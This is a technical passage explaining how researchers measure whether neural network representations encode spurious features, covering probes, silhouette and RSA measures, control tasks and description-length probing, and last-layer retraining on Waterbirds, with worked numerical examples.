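# Measuring invariance and cluster structure in learned neural representations

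## What it means to represent a class independently of a spurious feature

Each layer of a neural network that classifies images computes a list of numbers from the input image. This list, called a vector of activations, is the network's representation of the image at that layer. It can encode much more than the image's class. A network trained to recognise birds may also encode the lighting, the camera angle and the scenery behind the bird, whether or not its answer depends on them.

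Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience have several ways to measure what a representation encodes. They can use these measures to check whether a network represents a class independently of features that merely accompany it. The measures often give conflicting results for the same network, partly because "independently" has more than one meaning and partly because of how the measures are calculated.

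### Birds on land and water

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset, which illustrates the problem. Each image is a photograph of a bird pasted onto a new background of either water or land. A classifier must decide whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land. The test images divide each class evenly between the two backgrounds.

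In Waterbirds, the class is the kind of bird. The bird's appearance is the core feature, the property that defines the class and should determine the prediction. The background is a spurious feature, which correlates with the class in the training data but does not define it. A group consists of all inputs that have the same class and the same value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. Two of them are rare in training; for example, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

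Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet50, to minimise its average error on these images. The trained network classified every training image correctly. On new images with the same mix of groups, its accuracy was 97.3% overall but 60.0% in its worst group. Low worst-group accuracy is the usual sign that a classifier relies on a spurious feature, but it measures only the network's answers and doesn't show what the representation contains.

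Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, formalize the distinction by dividing an input into two parts. Within each class, the core part has the same distribution in training and testing, while the distribution of the spurious part changes. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the conditions in which the classifier will be used. If gulls always appeared over water in those conditions too, the water would not be spurious. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, likewise leave it to the analyst to decide what is spurious in a given application.

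### Removal, transfer and non-reliance

In the strictest sense, a representation is invariant to a spurious feature if nobody can decode the feature from it. *Constrained latent state modeling* (2026) expresses this as statistical independence, z ⊥ c, where z is the representation and c the unwanted factor. Designers usually approach it by penalising the mutual information I(z; c), which is zero exactly when the two are independent. Mutual information is hard to estimate, however. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) describes one method, which trains a second network to estimate how much more likely a representation is once the unwanted factor is known. The paper tests this method on handwritten digits partly hidden behind clutter, with the pattern of clutter as the unwanted factor.

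A correlation between the class and the spurious feature complicates any test of whether the feature has been removed. Suppose a representation encoded only the kind of bird. On the Waterbirds training images, an observer could still guess the background with 95% accuracy by guessing water for every waterbird and land for every landbird. On the evenly divided test images, the same rule would be right half the time, which is chance.

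Even on balanced data, a representation with the background fully removed must carry no information about the background, both overall and within each class. Suppose the class y is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, the background s is +1 for water and −1 for land, and the representation is the single number y × s. On balanced data, this number does not help predict the background overall. Among waterbirds, however, it equals s, so it determines the background.

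Transfer is a weaker sense of independence. It holds when a simple classifier trained to predict the class from representations at one value of the spurious feature also works at another value. For example, a classifier trained on birds over land would also work on birds over water. Transfer requires only that the class lie along the same direction in both conditions.

Non-reliance means that the network's output does not change with the spurious feature, whether or not the representation encodes it. Veitch and colleagues call the formal version counterfactual invariance. Let X(s) be the input as it would have been with the spurious feature set to s and everything else left alone. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for all values s and s′. In one of their examples, a program predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review, and replacing "Adam Sandler"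 with "Hugh Grant" should not change the prediction.

Ordinary data contain only one version of each input, so analysts often have to settle for a statistical check. Veitch and colleagues show that the right check depends on the causal structure. Where the label causes the input, as when a reviewer's rating shapes the text, the outputs must be independent of the spurious feature within each class. Under some other causal structures, they must be independent of it overall, and the two conditions are generally incompatible. Passing the appropriate check is necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient. For example, changing the background could raise the scores of half the waterbirds and lower those of the other half without changing the overall distribution of scores.

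Neither transfer nor non-reliance implies removal, as a small example shows. Suppose the representation is the pair (y, s), where y is the class and s is the background, and the network's output depends only on y. A class probe trained over land works perfectly over water, and the output never changes with the background, yet a probe can still read the background from s. The same can happen in real networks. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) point out in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* that a final linear layer computes its prediction as W × h, where h is the representation and W is a matrix of weights. Any part of h that W multiplies to zero has no effect on the prediction, and such parts exist whenever the layer has fewer outputs than inputs.

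The two weaker senses do not imply each other. In the example just given, a different final layer could weigh s heavily, so that the network relies on the background even though a class probe transfers. Conversely, suppose the representation is (y, 3ys) and the output again depends only on the first number. The network then does not rely on the background. But over water the second number equals 3y, and a new probe trained there will normally give it most of the weight because it is larger. Over land the second number is −3y, so the probe gets every bird wrong.

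Experiments have found networks that classify altered images correctly even though the alteration changes their representations. Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, trained image classifiers on data in which only some categories appeared blurred, noisy or otherwise altered. When few categories were altered, the networks recognised altered test images of those categories very well but did badly on altered images of the rest. If alteration had left the representation unchanged, the networks would have recognised altered images of every category. They mostly assigned altered images of the other categories to categories they had seen altered in training, which suggests that they had come to use the alteration itself as a clue. Invariance emerged only as the number of altered categories grew.

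Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, distinguish discarding a feature from factorizing it, which means representing it along directions at right angles to those that carry the other information. They took 100 scenes, varied the background, the lighting, the object's pose and the camera's viewpoint one at a time, and recorded the responses of many networks. Training made all four features more factorized than in an untrained network. It typically made representations less sensitive to background and lighting, but more sensitive to pose and viewpoint. In recordings from monkeys' visual cortex, they rotated the data so that class differences overlapped with the variation inside classes, without changing the amount of either, and object identity became much harder to decode. A class can evidently be easy to decode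 while other features remain strongly present, provided that they vary along other directions.

### The basic measures

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on frozen representations to predict a chosen property. For a property with two values, a linear probe computes w · z + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation z plus a constant, and predicts one value if the result is positive and the other if negative. Its accuracy is the share of held-out inputs it classifies correctly. A property is decodable when this accuracy is better than chance. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk note that accuracy depends on the probe as well as the representation, since a probe with enough capacity can memorise. If a linear probe fails, that is also limited evidence that the property has been removed, because a more flexible probe might still find it.

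Other measures work with distances. Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, introduced a score that compares the tightness of a cluster with its separation from others. For a point i, let a(i) be its mean distance to the other points of its own cluster. Let b(i) be its mean distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The silhouette score is then

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i)),

and the score of a whole dataset is the average over its points. It runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that points lie far closer to their own cluster than to any other, and a value near 0 means that they lie about as close to both. Rousseeuw meant it for clusters that an algorithm had found, but a researcher can equally use known labels, and calculate one silhouette by class and another by background. Because a single number merges two quantities, Trauwaert, Rousseeuw and Kaufman, in *Some Silhouette-Based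 Graphics for Clustering Interpretation*, suggested plotting tightness and separation on two axes.

A dissimilarity matrix is a table of the distances between the representations of every pair of inputs. The researcher chooses the distance measure, and the software package *THINGSvision* offers several, including Euclidean, cosine and correlation distance. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by correlating the corresponding entries of their matrices. *Representational geometry* explains that this removes the need to match individual units of one system with units of the other, so neuroscientists can compare a brain region with a computer model.

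One of the two matrices can also represent a hypothesis. For instance, a class-only hypothesis matrix has 0 for two inputs of the same class and 1 for two inputs of different classes. *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding* used four hypothesis matrices on 256 visual patterns, one each for contrast, colour, spatial frequency and orientation. The researchers designed the patterns to make the four matrices almost uncorrelated, so a match with one could not be mistaken for a match with another.

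A comparison of this kind covers only the inputs used in it, so two networks can agree closely on a dataset and still differ in which input changes leave their representations nearly unchanged. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) trained two copies of a network from different random starting points. On ordinary images, centered kernel alignment, a related similarity measure, was 0.97 out of 1 between the two networks. The researchers then generated altered images that one network represented almost exactly like the originals. In the other network, the similarity between the originals and the altered images was about 0.6.

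The paired-change score tests sensitivity directly. The researcher takes an input x, makes a copy x′ in which only the spurious feature differs, and calculates

(mean distance between z(x) and z(x′)) / (mean distance between the representations of two random inputs).

A score of 0 means the change has no effect on the representation, and a score of 1 means it moves the representation as far as replacing the input with a random one would. Researchers have used several variants of this score. *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2018) divided cosine distances by the median distance between random images. *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (Petrini, Favero and colleagues, 2021) used squared distances. The 2026 study *Transformation Behavior of Images in Latent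 Space* divided by the average distance to a random image, and found that colour changes moved the representations further than flipping or cropping did.

The score requires suitable pairs, which most datasets lack. Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, give the example of a standard dataset that labels cats but doesn't record their position or pose. They built their own images by pasting 61 objects onto nature scenes. The score also depends on its denominator. Petrini and colleagues measured how sensitive 15 network designs were to small smooth distortions of an image. This sensitivity predicted test error poorly when they divided it by the distance between random images, but the correlation rose to 0.97 when they divided it by sensitivity to random noise of the same size. A low paired-change score is therefore poor evidence that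 one network classifies better than another.

A t-SNE plot shows high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay near. Researchers usually colour the points by class or by another feature and look for clumps.

### A worked example

Suppose a network represents each picture by two numbers, (y, 3s), with y and s each +1 or −1 as before. The four groups are equally large and contain many points, and the noise is negligible, so the points sit in four tight piles at (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). Changing only the class moves a point by 2, changing only the background moves it by 6, and changing both moves it by √40, or about 6.32.

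Probes decode both features perfectly. The sign of the first number gives the class and the sign of the second gives the background.

A waterbird on water is at distance 0 from half of the other waterbirds, which are in the same pile, and at distance 6 from the other half, which are on land. For the silhouette by class, this gives a = 3. The landbirds are at distances 2 and 6.32, so b = 4.16 and the silhouette is (4.16 − 3) / 4.16, or about 0.28. For the silhouette by background, the other pictures with water are at distances 0 and 2, so a = 1. The pictures with land are at distances 6 and 6.32, so b = 6.16 and the silhouette is about 0.84. By symmetry, every other point has the same two scores.

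For RSA, the four group means make six pairs, with distances 2, 2, 6, 6, 6.32 and 6.32. The class-only hypothesis predicts 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which have a Pearson correlation of about −0.44 with the distances. The spurious-only hypothesis predicts 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which have a correlation of 1.00 after rounding.

Two random inputs are equally likely to be 0, 2, 6 or 6.32 apart, so their mean distance is 3.58. The paired-change score is therefore 6 / 3.58, or about 1.68, for the background and 2 / 3.58, or about 0.56, for the class.

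| Measure | Class y | Spurious feature s |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Silhouette score | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| RSA correlation over group means | −0.44 | 1.00 |
| Paired-change score | 0.56 | 1.68 |

The class has an axis to itself, yet it scores well below the background on every measure except the probe, because the background signal is larger. A linear probe can compensate for a signal's size by adjusting its weights. If the second number becomes three times as large, a weight one third as large gives the same predictions. A distance adds up squared differences without reweighting them, so here a change of background contributes 36 and a change of class contributes 4.

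Replacing the 3 with other values k makes the difference clearer. At k = 1, both silhouettes are 0.59. At k = 10, the silhouette by class falls to 0.10 and the silhouette by background rises to 0.95. Both probes stay at 100% throughout, and without noise they would do so even at k = 0.001, where the background has almost no influence on any distance. A perfect probe score shows that a feature is present but not how large it is. With realistic noise, the size does affect a probe's accuracy, because decoding depends on the gap between the feature's two values relative to the noise.

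The negative RSA value is not evidence that the class is missing. Over six pairs of group means, the two hypothesis matrices correlate at −0.5 with each other, so a representation that matches one of them perfectly must score below zero on the other. The class score also depends on the analyst's choices, and can be negative, zero or positive for the same representation. Comparing individual pictures instead of group means brings in pairs from the same group, and the correlations become 0.22 for the class and 0.96 for the background. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* used Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the values. Applied to the group means here, Spearman correlation gives 0 for the class and 0.87 for the background.

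The paired-change score similarly depends on how pairs are drawn and which distance is used. Speicher and colleagues draw both versions of an input at random, so with a two-valued feature half of the pairs do not differ, and the scores here would halve to 0.84 and 0.28. These exactly equal the silhouettes, because the two formulas reduce to the same expression for four noiseless groups at the corners of a rectangle. With squared distances, which Petrini and colleagues use, the scores are 1.8 and 0.2.

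Some real networks may come close to this sum of parts. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, studied image encoders trained on captioned images, such as CLIP and SigLIP 2. They made 300,000 scenes by pasting objects onto backgrounds, then measured the cosine similarity between each scene's representation and the sum of its object's and background's representations. The average was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.72 for a network of similar design trained on labelled images. They conclude that the background remains strongly encoded, but the score is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If object and background representations were at right angles, an encoder that dropped the background completely would still score 0.71, and more if the two pointed in similar directions. An encoder that gave the background three times the length of the object,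 as in the example above, would score 0.89.

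## Probing networks trained on controlled shapes, textures and colours

Many features of a photograph vary together, which makes it hard to tell which of them a network encodes. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, avoided this problem by generating their own images. They controlled which features predicted the label, and how reliably, then used linear probes to measure which features networks encoded before and after training.

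### Images, networks and probes

The main dataset, Trifeature, has 100,000 images. Each shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. A second dataset uses Navon figures, in which small copies of one letter form another, larger letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small letter as the texture.

The researchers trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify one feature, the target, while the other features varied independently of it. The Trifeature training images covered seven values of each feature. The test images showed the same seven target values, but each image had at least one other feature with a value absent from the training images. For example, a network might be trained to classify colours using images without squares, triangles or circles, then tested on the colours of those shapes.

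A network can pass this test even if its representation still contains the other features. To find out whether it does, Hermann and Lampinen trained a probe for each feature on representations from the networks' upper layers. Each probe computed one weighted sum per possible value of its feature and predicted the value with the largest sum. The features were uncorrelated in the probes' images, unlike bird and background in the Waterbirds training images, so a colour probe could not use shape to predict colour. Chance accuracy was 14.3% (one in seven) for Trifeature and 4.3% (one in 23) for the Navon letters.

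### Before and after training

Probes scored well above chance even on untrained networks, whose weights are random. A random filter responds differently to red and blue, for instance, so its output depends on colour without any training. The probes decoded colour perfectly from untrained ResNet-50 and from the last convolutional layer of untrained AlexNet. Shape was the next easiest to decode, followed by texture. For the Navon figures, accuracy for both letters was over 60% in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and about 25% in ResNet-50.

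In untrained AlexNet, accuracy fell in the fully connected layers that follow the convolutional ones. The width of these layers may explain part of the fall. The last convolutional layer outputs 9,216 numbers per image, but the researchers had narrowed the next two layers to 29 numbers each for Trifeature. They left the effect of width to future work.

Training enhanced the target feature, so probes decoded it better than in the untrained network unless accuracy was already at ceiling. Training only partly suppressed the other features, although they were useless for the task. Probes decoded them worse than in the untrained network but still better than chance.

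How we interpret a probe's accuracy depends on the baseline. If a colour probe scored 60% on a network trained to name shapes, colour would seem strongly encoded compared with chance, which is 14.3%. But the probe scores 100% on the untrained network, so training would have made colour much less decodable.

### When two features predict the label

In another experiment, two features predicted the label equally well. If every triangle is red and every trapezoid orange, for example, a network can predict the label from either shape or colour, and its accuracy on images with the same pairing won't show which it has used. Hermann and Lampinen therefore probed the trained networks with images in which the features were uncorrelated again.

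When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet and shape much less so. When shape and texture both predicted it perfectly, shape was more decodable. Training sometimes made the less decodable feature harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network. This happened to shape in two of AlexNet's three probed layers and to texture in one. In ResNet-50, colour was also more decodable than shape, and shape more decodable than texture.

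In both pairs of visual features, the preferred feature was the one that had been more decodable before training. The researchers suggest that probing an untrained network could predict, with little compute, which features it will use. Two pairs are limited evidence for such a rule, however, because chance alone would produce the same pattern a quarter of the time.

They also varied how often a second feature matched the target. At a setting of 0.5, for instance, half of the triangles were red and the rest had other colours. Training generally suppressed the second feature or left it unchanged, and the effect was about the same at most settings. Training slightly enhanced the feature only when the match reached 0.9. They had expected it to become more decodable as the match improved.

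### An easy feature against a more reliable one

To test whether networks prefer easy features to reliable ones, Hermann and Lampinen replaced the images with strings of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half carried a hard feature, which was whether exactly one of two particular digits was 1. No linear layer can compute this function, called exclusive-or (XOR). The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy feature matched it, from 50% to 100%.

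The researchers trained small networks on 256 examples, then measured reliance on each feature with test data in which the other feature was uninformative. The networks relied on the hard feature when the easy one was a poor guide to the label. But the easy feature already dominated when it matched the label 80% of the time, before it was as reliable as the hard one. The hard feature was still the better guide at that point. Because the two features' errors were independent, it was right about 69% of the time when they disagreed.

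Probes could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it did not predict the label, but they could decode the hard one reliably only when the network used it. More flexible probes, with a hidden layer and 2,048 training examples, did little better. Yet probes could recover a single input digit with about 80% accuracy, against 50% by chance, even if the feature it belonged to did not predict the label. The networks had therefore retained some information about the separate digits while making their combination hard to recover. If a probe recovers each of two digits with 80% accuracy and the errors are independent, combining the results gives the correct XOR only 68% of the time.

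Here too, the preferred feature was easier to decode before training, with accuracy of about 75% for the easy feature and chance for the hard one. The easy feature also dominated RSA comparisons between these networks. Not every neglected feature disappears as the hard one did here. In networks trained on photographs, the core feature is often still represented even when the network relies on a spurious one.

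### Comparing a score with an untrained network

The simplest baseline for a probe is chance accuracy or, when some values are more common than others, the accuracy of always guessing the most common one. An untrained network with the same architecture is usually a stricter baseline, because it shows how much a probe can decode from the input and the architecture alone.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a molecule-generating network for a range of chemical properties. The probe score for drug-likeness was 0.586 in the trained network and 0.581 in an untrained one, and the scores for every other property differed by at most 0.036. Only the trained network could generate molecules that scored well, so training had clearly changed it, but the probes did not detect what it had learned.

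*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a significance test. A researcher probes the trained network and B randomised copies of it, then calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. In the language model BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat chance at every layer, but no layer did significantly better than the randomised copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. In a test on another language model, Pythia-160m, the randomised copies kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), and only the layers above them were randomised. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the locations of named places, and the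 trained model clearly beat the randomised copies by the final layers.

A layer that fails this test may still encode the feature, because the test measures only what training has added to the score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that, for parts of speech, much of the information is already in the word embeddings and survives random layers.

Probe scores can also get so close to 100% that they hide later changes. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), the median accuracy of probes for 164 concepts was 65.3% in an untrained language model and 99.8% at the first saved stage of training, with chance at 50%. Nearly all scores then stayed near 100%, so they could not be used to rank later stages.

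### Control tasks with random labels

A high score may also reflect what the probe has memorised. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task to check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word had, using the vector that ELMo, a language model, gives each word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. These tags have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which tag belongs to which word.

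Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table shows selectivity for several probes, in percentage points. The untrained network had random layers on top of ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Representation | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
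| ELMo, layer 1 | Hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The first three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units memorises random tags far better, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weaker evidence about the representation. Selectivity also distinguishes representations with similar accuracy. ELMo's second layer scores only 0.3 points higher than the untrained network on real tags but 10.8 points higher in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the second layer rely less on recognising individual words.

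Hermann and Lampinen did not use a control task. A control task for Trifeature could assign a random label to each of the 1,000 combinations of shape, texture and colour, then test the probe on new images of the same combinations.

### The dispute over probe capacity

Control tasks favour simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a property T and a representation R. Any probe q provides a lower bound on it:

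I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the representation, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average prediction loss. A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best one they can find, however complex. On this account, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that, by this argument, a representation never contains more information about a property than the original sentence or image, because processing an input cannot add information. A Trifeature image already determines its shape, and the 32 digits determine the XOR feature. Enhancement must therefore mean that a trained layer loses less of this information than an untrained one, or arranges it so that a linear probe can use it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the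 field needs a formal definition of how easy a property is to extract.

They also propose comparing a representation with a reduced version of itself, such as one that keeps each word's identity but discards its context. For parts of speech, BERT's full representation gave a higher estimate of mutual information than the reduced version in only five of eleven languages, so most of the information needed for tagging evidently comes from the words themselves.

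Another objection is that the control task, which is meant to measure only the probe's capacity to memorise, also depends on how well the probe can recognise each word from its representation. The linear probe's control accuracy accordingly ranges from 65.2% to 75.7% in the table, depending on the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions whether the control task measures only memorisation, after testing a probe that prompts a language model instead of training a separate classifier. This probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

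### Measuring the effort a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard a property is to extract as well as how accurately a probe predicts it. They imagine a sender who must send the labels to a receiver who has only the representations. If a shared probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. With seven equally common shapes, a label takes 2.81 bits without a probe and 0.15 bits with a probe that assigns the correct shape a probability of 0.9.

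The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, however, so the total must include the cost of obtaining one. In the online version, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without any help. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next, retraining as more labels arrive. If the first block has t₁ labels and there are K possible values, the total length is

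L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A property that a probe can learn from few examples gives a short code. The variational version instead charges for the probe's weights directly, so a property that a simple probe can predict gives a short code.

The two versions mostly agreed. In a test on ELMo's word embeddings, which Voita and Titov call layer 0, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so selectivity would be negative. Yet the variational code was longer for the random tags (267 kilobits) than for the real ones (163), because the probe needed far more complex weights to memorise the random tags. Across ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy was no higher for the real tags in eight, while the code was shorter for them in all ten.

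Code length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. For parts of speech, ELMo's first layer reached 97.8% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for a version with random layers, and its variational code was 209 kilobits instead of 273. But for coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the variational code for ELMo's second layer was slightly longer in the trained network (56.8 kilobits) than in the random one (54.3). The online code was shorter in the trained network, at 55 kilobits compared with 65.

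This approach partly reconciles the two sides. Mutual information limits how much any probe can shorten the code, as Pimentel and colleagues would expect, while counting the effort of training the probe penalises memorisation, as Hewitt and Liang wanted.

### How fitting a probe affects its score

More recent work shows that a probe's training data and fitting method matter as much as its size. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes on ResNet50 representations to detect 148 kinds of object in photographs. They then trained a second probe to recognise photographs that the original had wrongly classified as containing its object. The second probe never saw the object in training, but detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the original and 50% by chance. Much of the original's accuracy could therefore have come from features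 that merely accompany the object.

The Trifeature probes avoided this problem because their training images had uncorrelated features. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how correlation between two concepts in the training data affects probes, using generated sentences with known sentiment, topic, tense and voice. The probes tracked their concepts about equally well at correlations up to 0.5, but deteriorated above that.

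Even with good data, many different probes can fit equally well. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained each probe on 100 photographs, far fewer than the number of values in each representation. Every probe classified its training photographs perfectly, so which of the many perfect solutions it reached depended on the optimisation method. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, also affects which solution a probe reaches. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a probe's training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% as the penalty changed, but the features with the largest weights changed greatly. *RAPTOR* (2026) also found that the behaviour of logistic probes depends heavily on regularisation.

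Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why the penalty can matter so much. They studied linear probes for numerical properties and calculated the weight that a probe gives to each independent direction of variation in the representation:

w = covariance with the property / (variance along the direction + λ/n),

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose a direction has a variance of only 0.0001 and, by accident, a covariance of 0.001 with the property. Without a penalty, its weight is 10. If λ/n is 0.1, the weight falls to 0.01. A direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 hardly changes, going from 0.5 to 0.45. Without a penalty, a probe can therefore depend mostly on tiny variations that the network ignores.

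The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, with probes for people's birth years. They replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with a second person's and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. The unpenalised probe fitted the data better, with a mean squared error of 0.07 compared with 0.25 for the penalised one. But replacing the value along its direction had almost no effect on the prediction, while doing the same with the penalised probe roughly halved the mean squared difference between the predicted decade and the second person's.

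Held-out data revealed the unpenalised probe's weakness in Llama-2-7B, where its error on new people rose to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the penalised probe. They did not reveal it in a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process. There the unpenalised probe's held-out error was less than a tenth of the penalised probe's, but intervening on the direction it found still had almost no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by how much such interventions change the output. Hermann and Lampinen chose theirs by validation accuracy, which suits their question about what a linear probe can recover but does not identify the directions that the networks used.

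## Waterbirds: decoding the bird and the background

A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may never have learned what a waterbird looks like, or its representation may encode the bird well while its last layer gives too much weight to the background. Worst-group accuracy is low in both cases, but probes trained on balanced images can distinguish them.

### Four groups of unequal size

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, list the size of each group in Waterbirds.

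| Group | Training images | Share of training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% | 467 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% | 466 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% | 133 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% | 133 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images but wrong on every image in the two rare groups. Misclassifying every waterbird on land and nothing else would lower average accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

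The average can also hide the problem in test results, because researchers usually weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training images. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks with a mean accuracy of 98.1% by this calculation but a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%. The gap was larger on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious feature. Blond men make up only 1% of its training images. Mean accuracy was 95.3% and worst-group accuracy was 46.9%.

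### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues measured how well a trained network represents the core feature by replacing its last layer. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced training images.
2. Freeze the network, discard its last layer and record its representation of each validation image. For ResNet-50, this is a list of 2,048 numbers.
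3. Balance the validation images by keeping all of the smallest group and drawing equally many at random from each of the others. For Waterbirds, this gives 133 images per group, or 532 in total.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, to predict the class from these representations. An L1 penalty on the size of the weights sets many of them to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, average the weights and measure worst-group accuracy on the test images.

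The new last layer is a linear probe for the class. As with the Trifeature probes, it is trained on balanced images, so the other feature, here the background, does not help it predict the class. A probe that used the background would do badly on birds in unusual places, which would lower its worst-group accuracy. High worst-group accuracy therefore means that a linear classifier can recognise the bird from the frozen representation on either background.

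On Waterbirds, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Mean accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is a useful clue when most test images resemble the training images.

The 532 balanced images alone could not have taught the network to recognise birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on them, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%. The probe's score does depend on how they fit it, however. Without the L1 penalty, the score was 87.7%, about five points lower than with it.

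The networks' behaviour varied much more than their representations did. Across eight combinations of training settings, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before the last layer was retrained, and from 88.0% to 93.1% afterwards. Networks trained without any images from the two rare groups scored 31.9%, and retraining the last layer on data that included those groups raised this to 89.9%.

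### Replacing the background with grey

If a network has learned to recognise birds, it should do better on difficult images once the background is gone. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and trained them on several versions of Waterbirds. They then replaced the scenery in the test images with plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

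| Training images | Original test images | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Each network uses its own last layer here instead of a probe. That layer must therefore give considerable weight to the bird, even in the network trained without any birds on the wrong background.

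The last row shows that low worst-group accuracy can have other causes. A network trained only on grey backgrounds could not have learned from Waterbirds that waterbirds appear on water, yet it did barely better on the original images than the network trained at 95% correlation. Unfamiliar scenery may have lowered its accuracy, or the network may have kept associations from ImageNet.

Kirichenko and colleagues also examined the logits, the scores that a network converts into class probabilities. The logit for a whole image was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a gull adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3, so the total is −1 and the network predicts "landbird". If grey replaces the forest, the score is 2 and the network classifies the gull correctly.

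Birds can also interfere with classifying backgrounds. Networks trained to classify the background, with the bird as the spurious feature at 95% correlation, had a worst-group accuracy of 77.4% on the original images and 93.1% on images without birds. Networks evidently have no fixed bias toward background features, at least on this dataset.

### Dominoes and the limits of decoding

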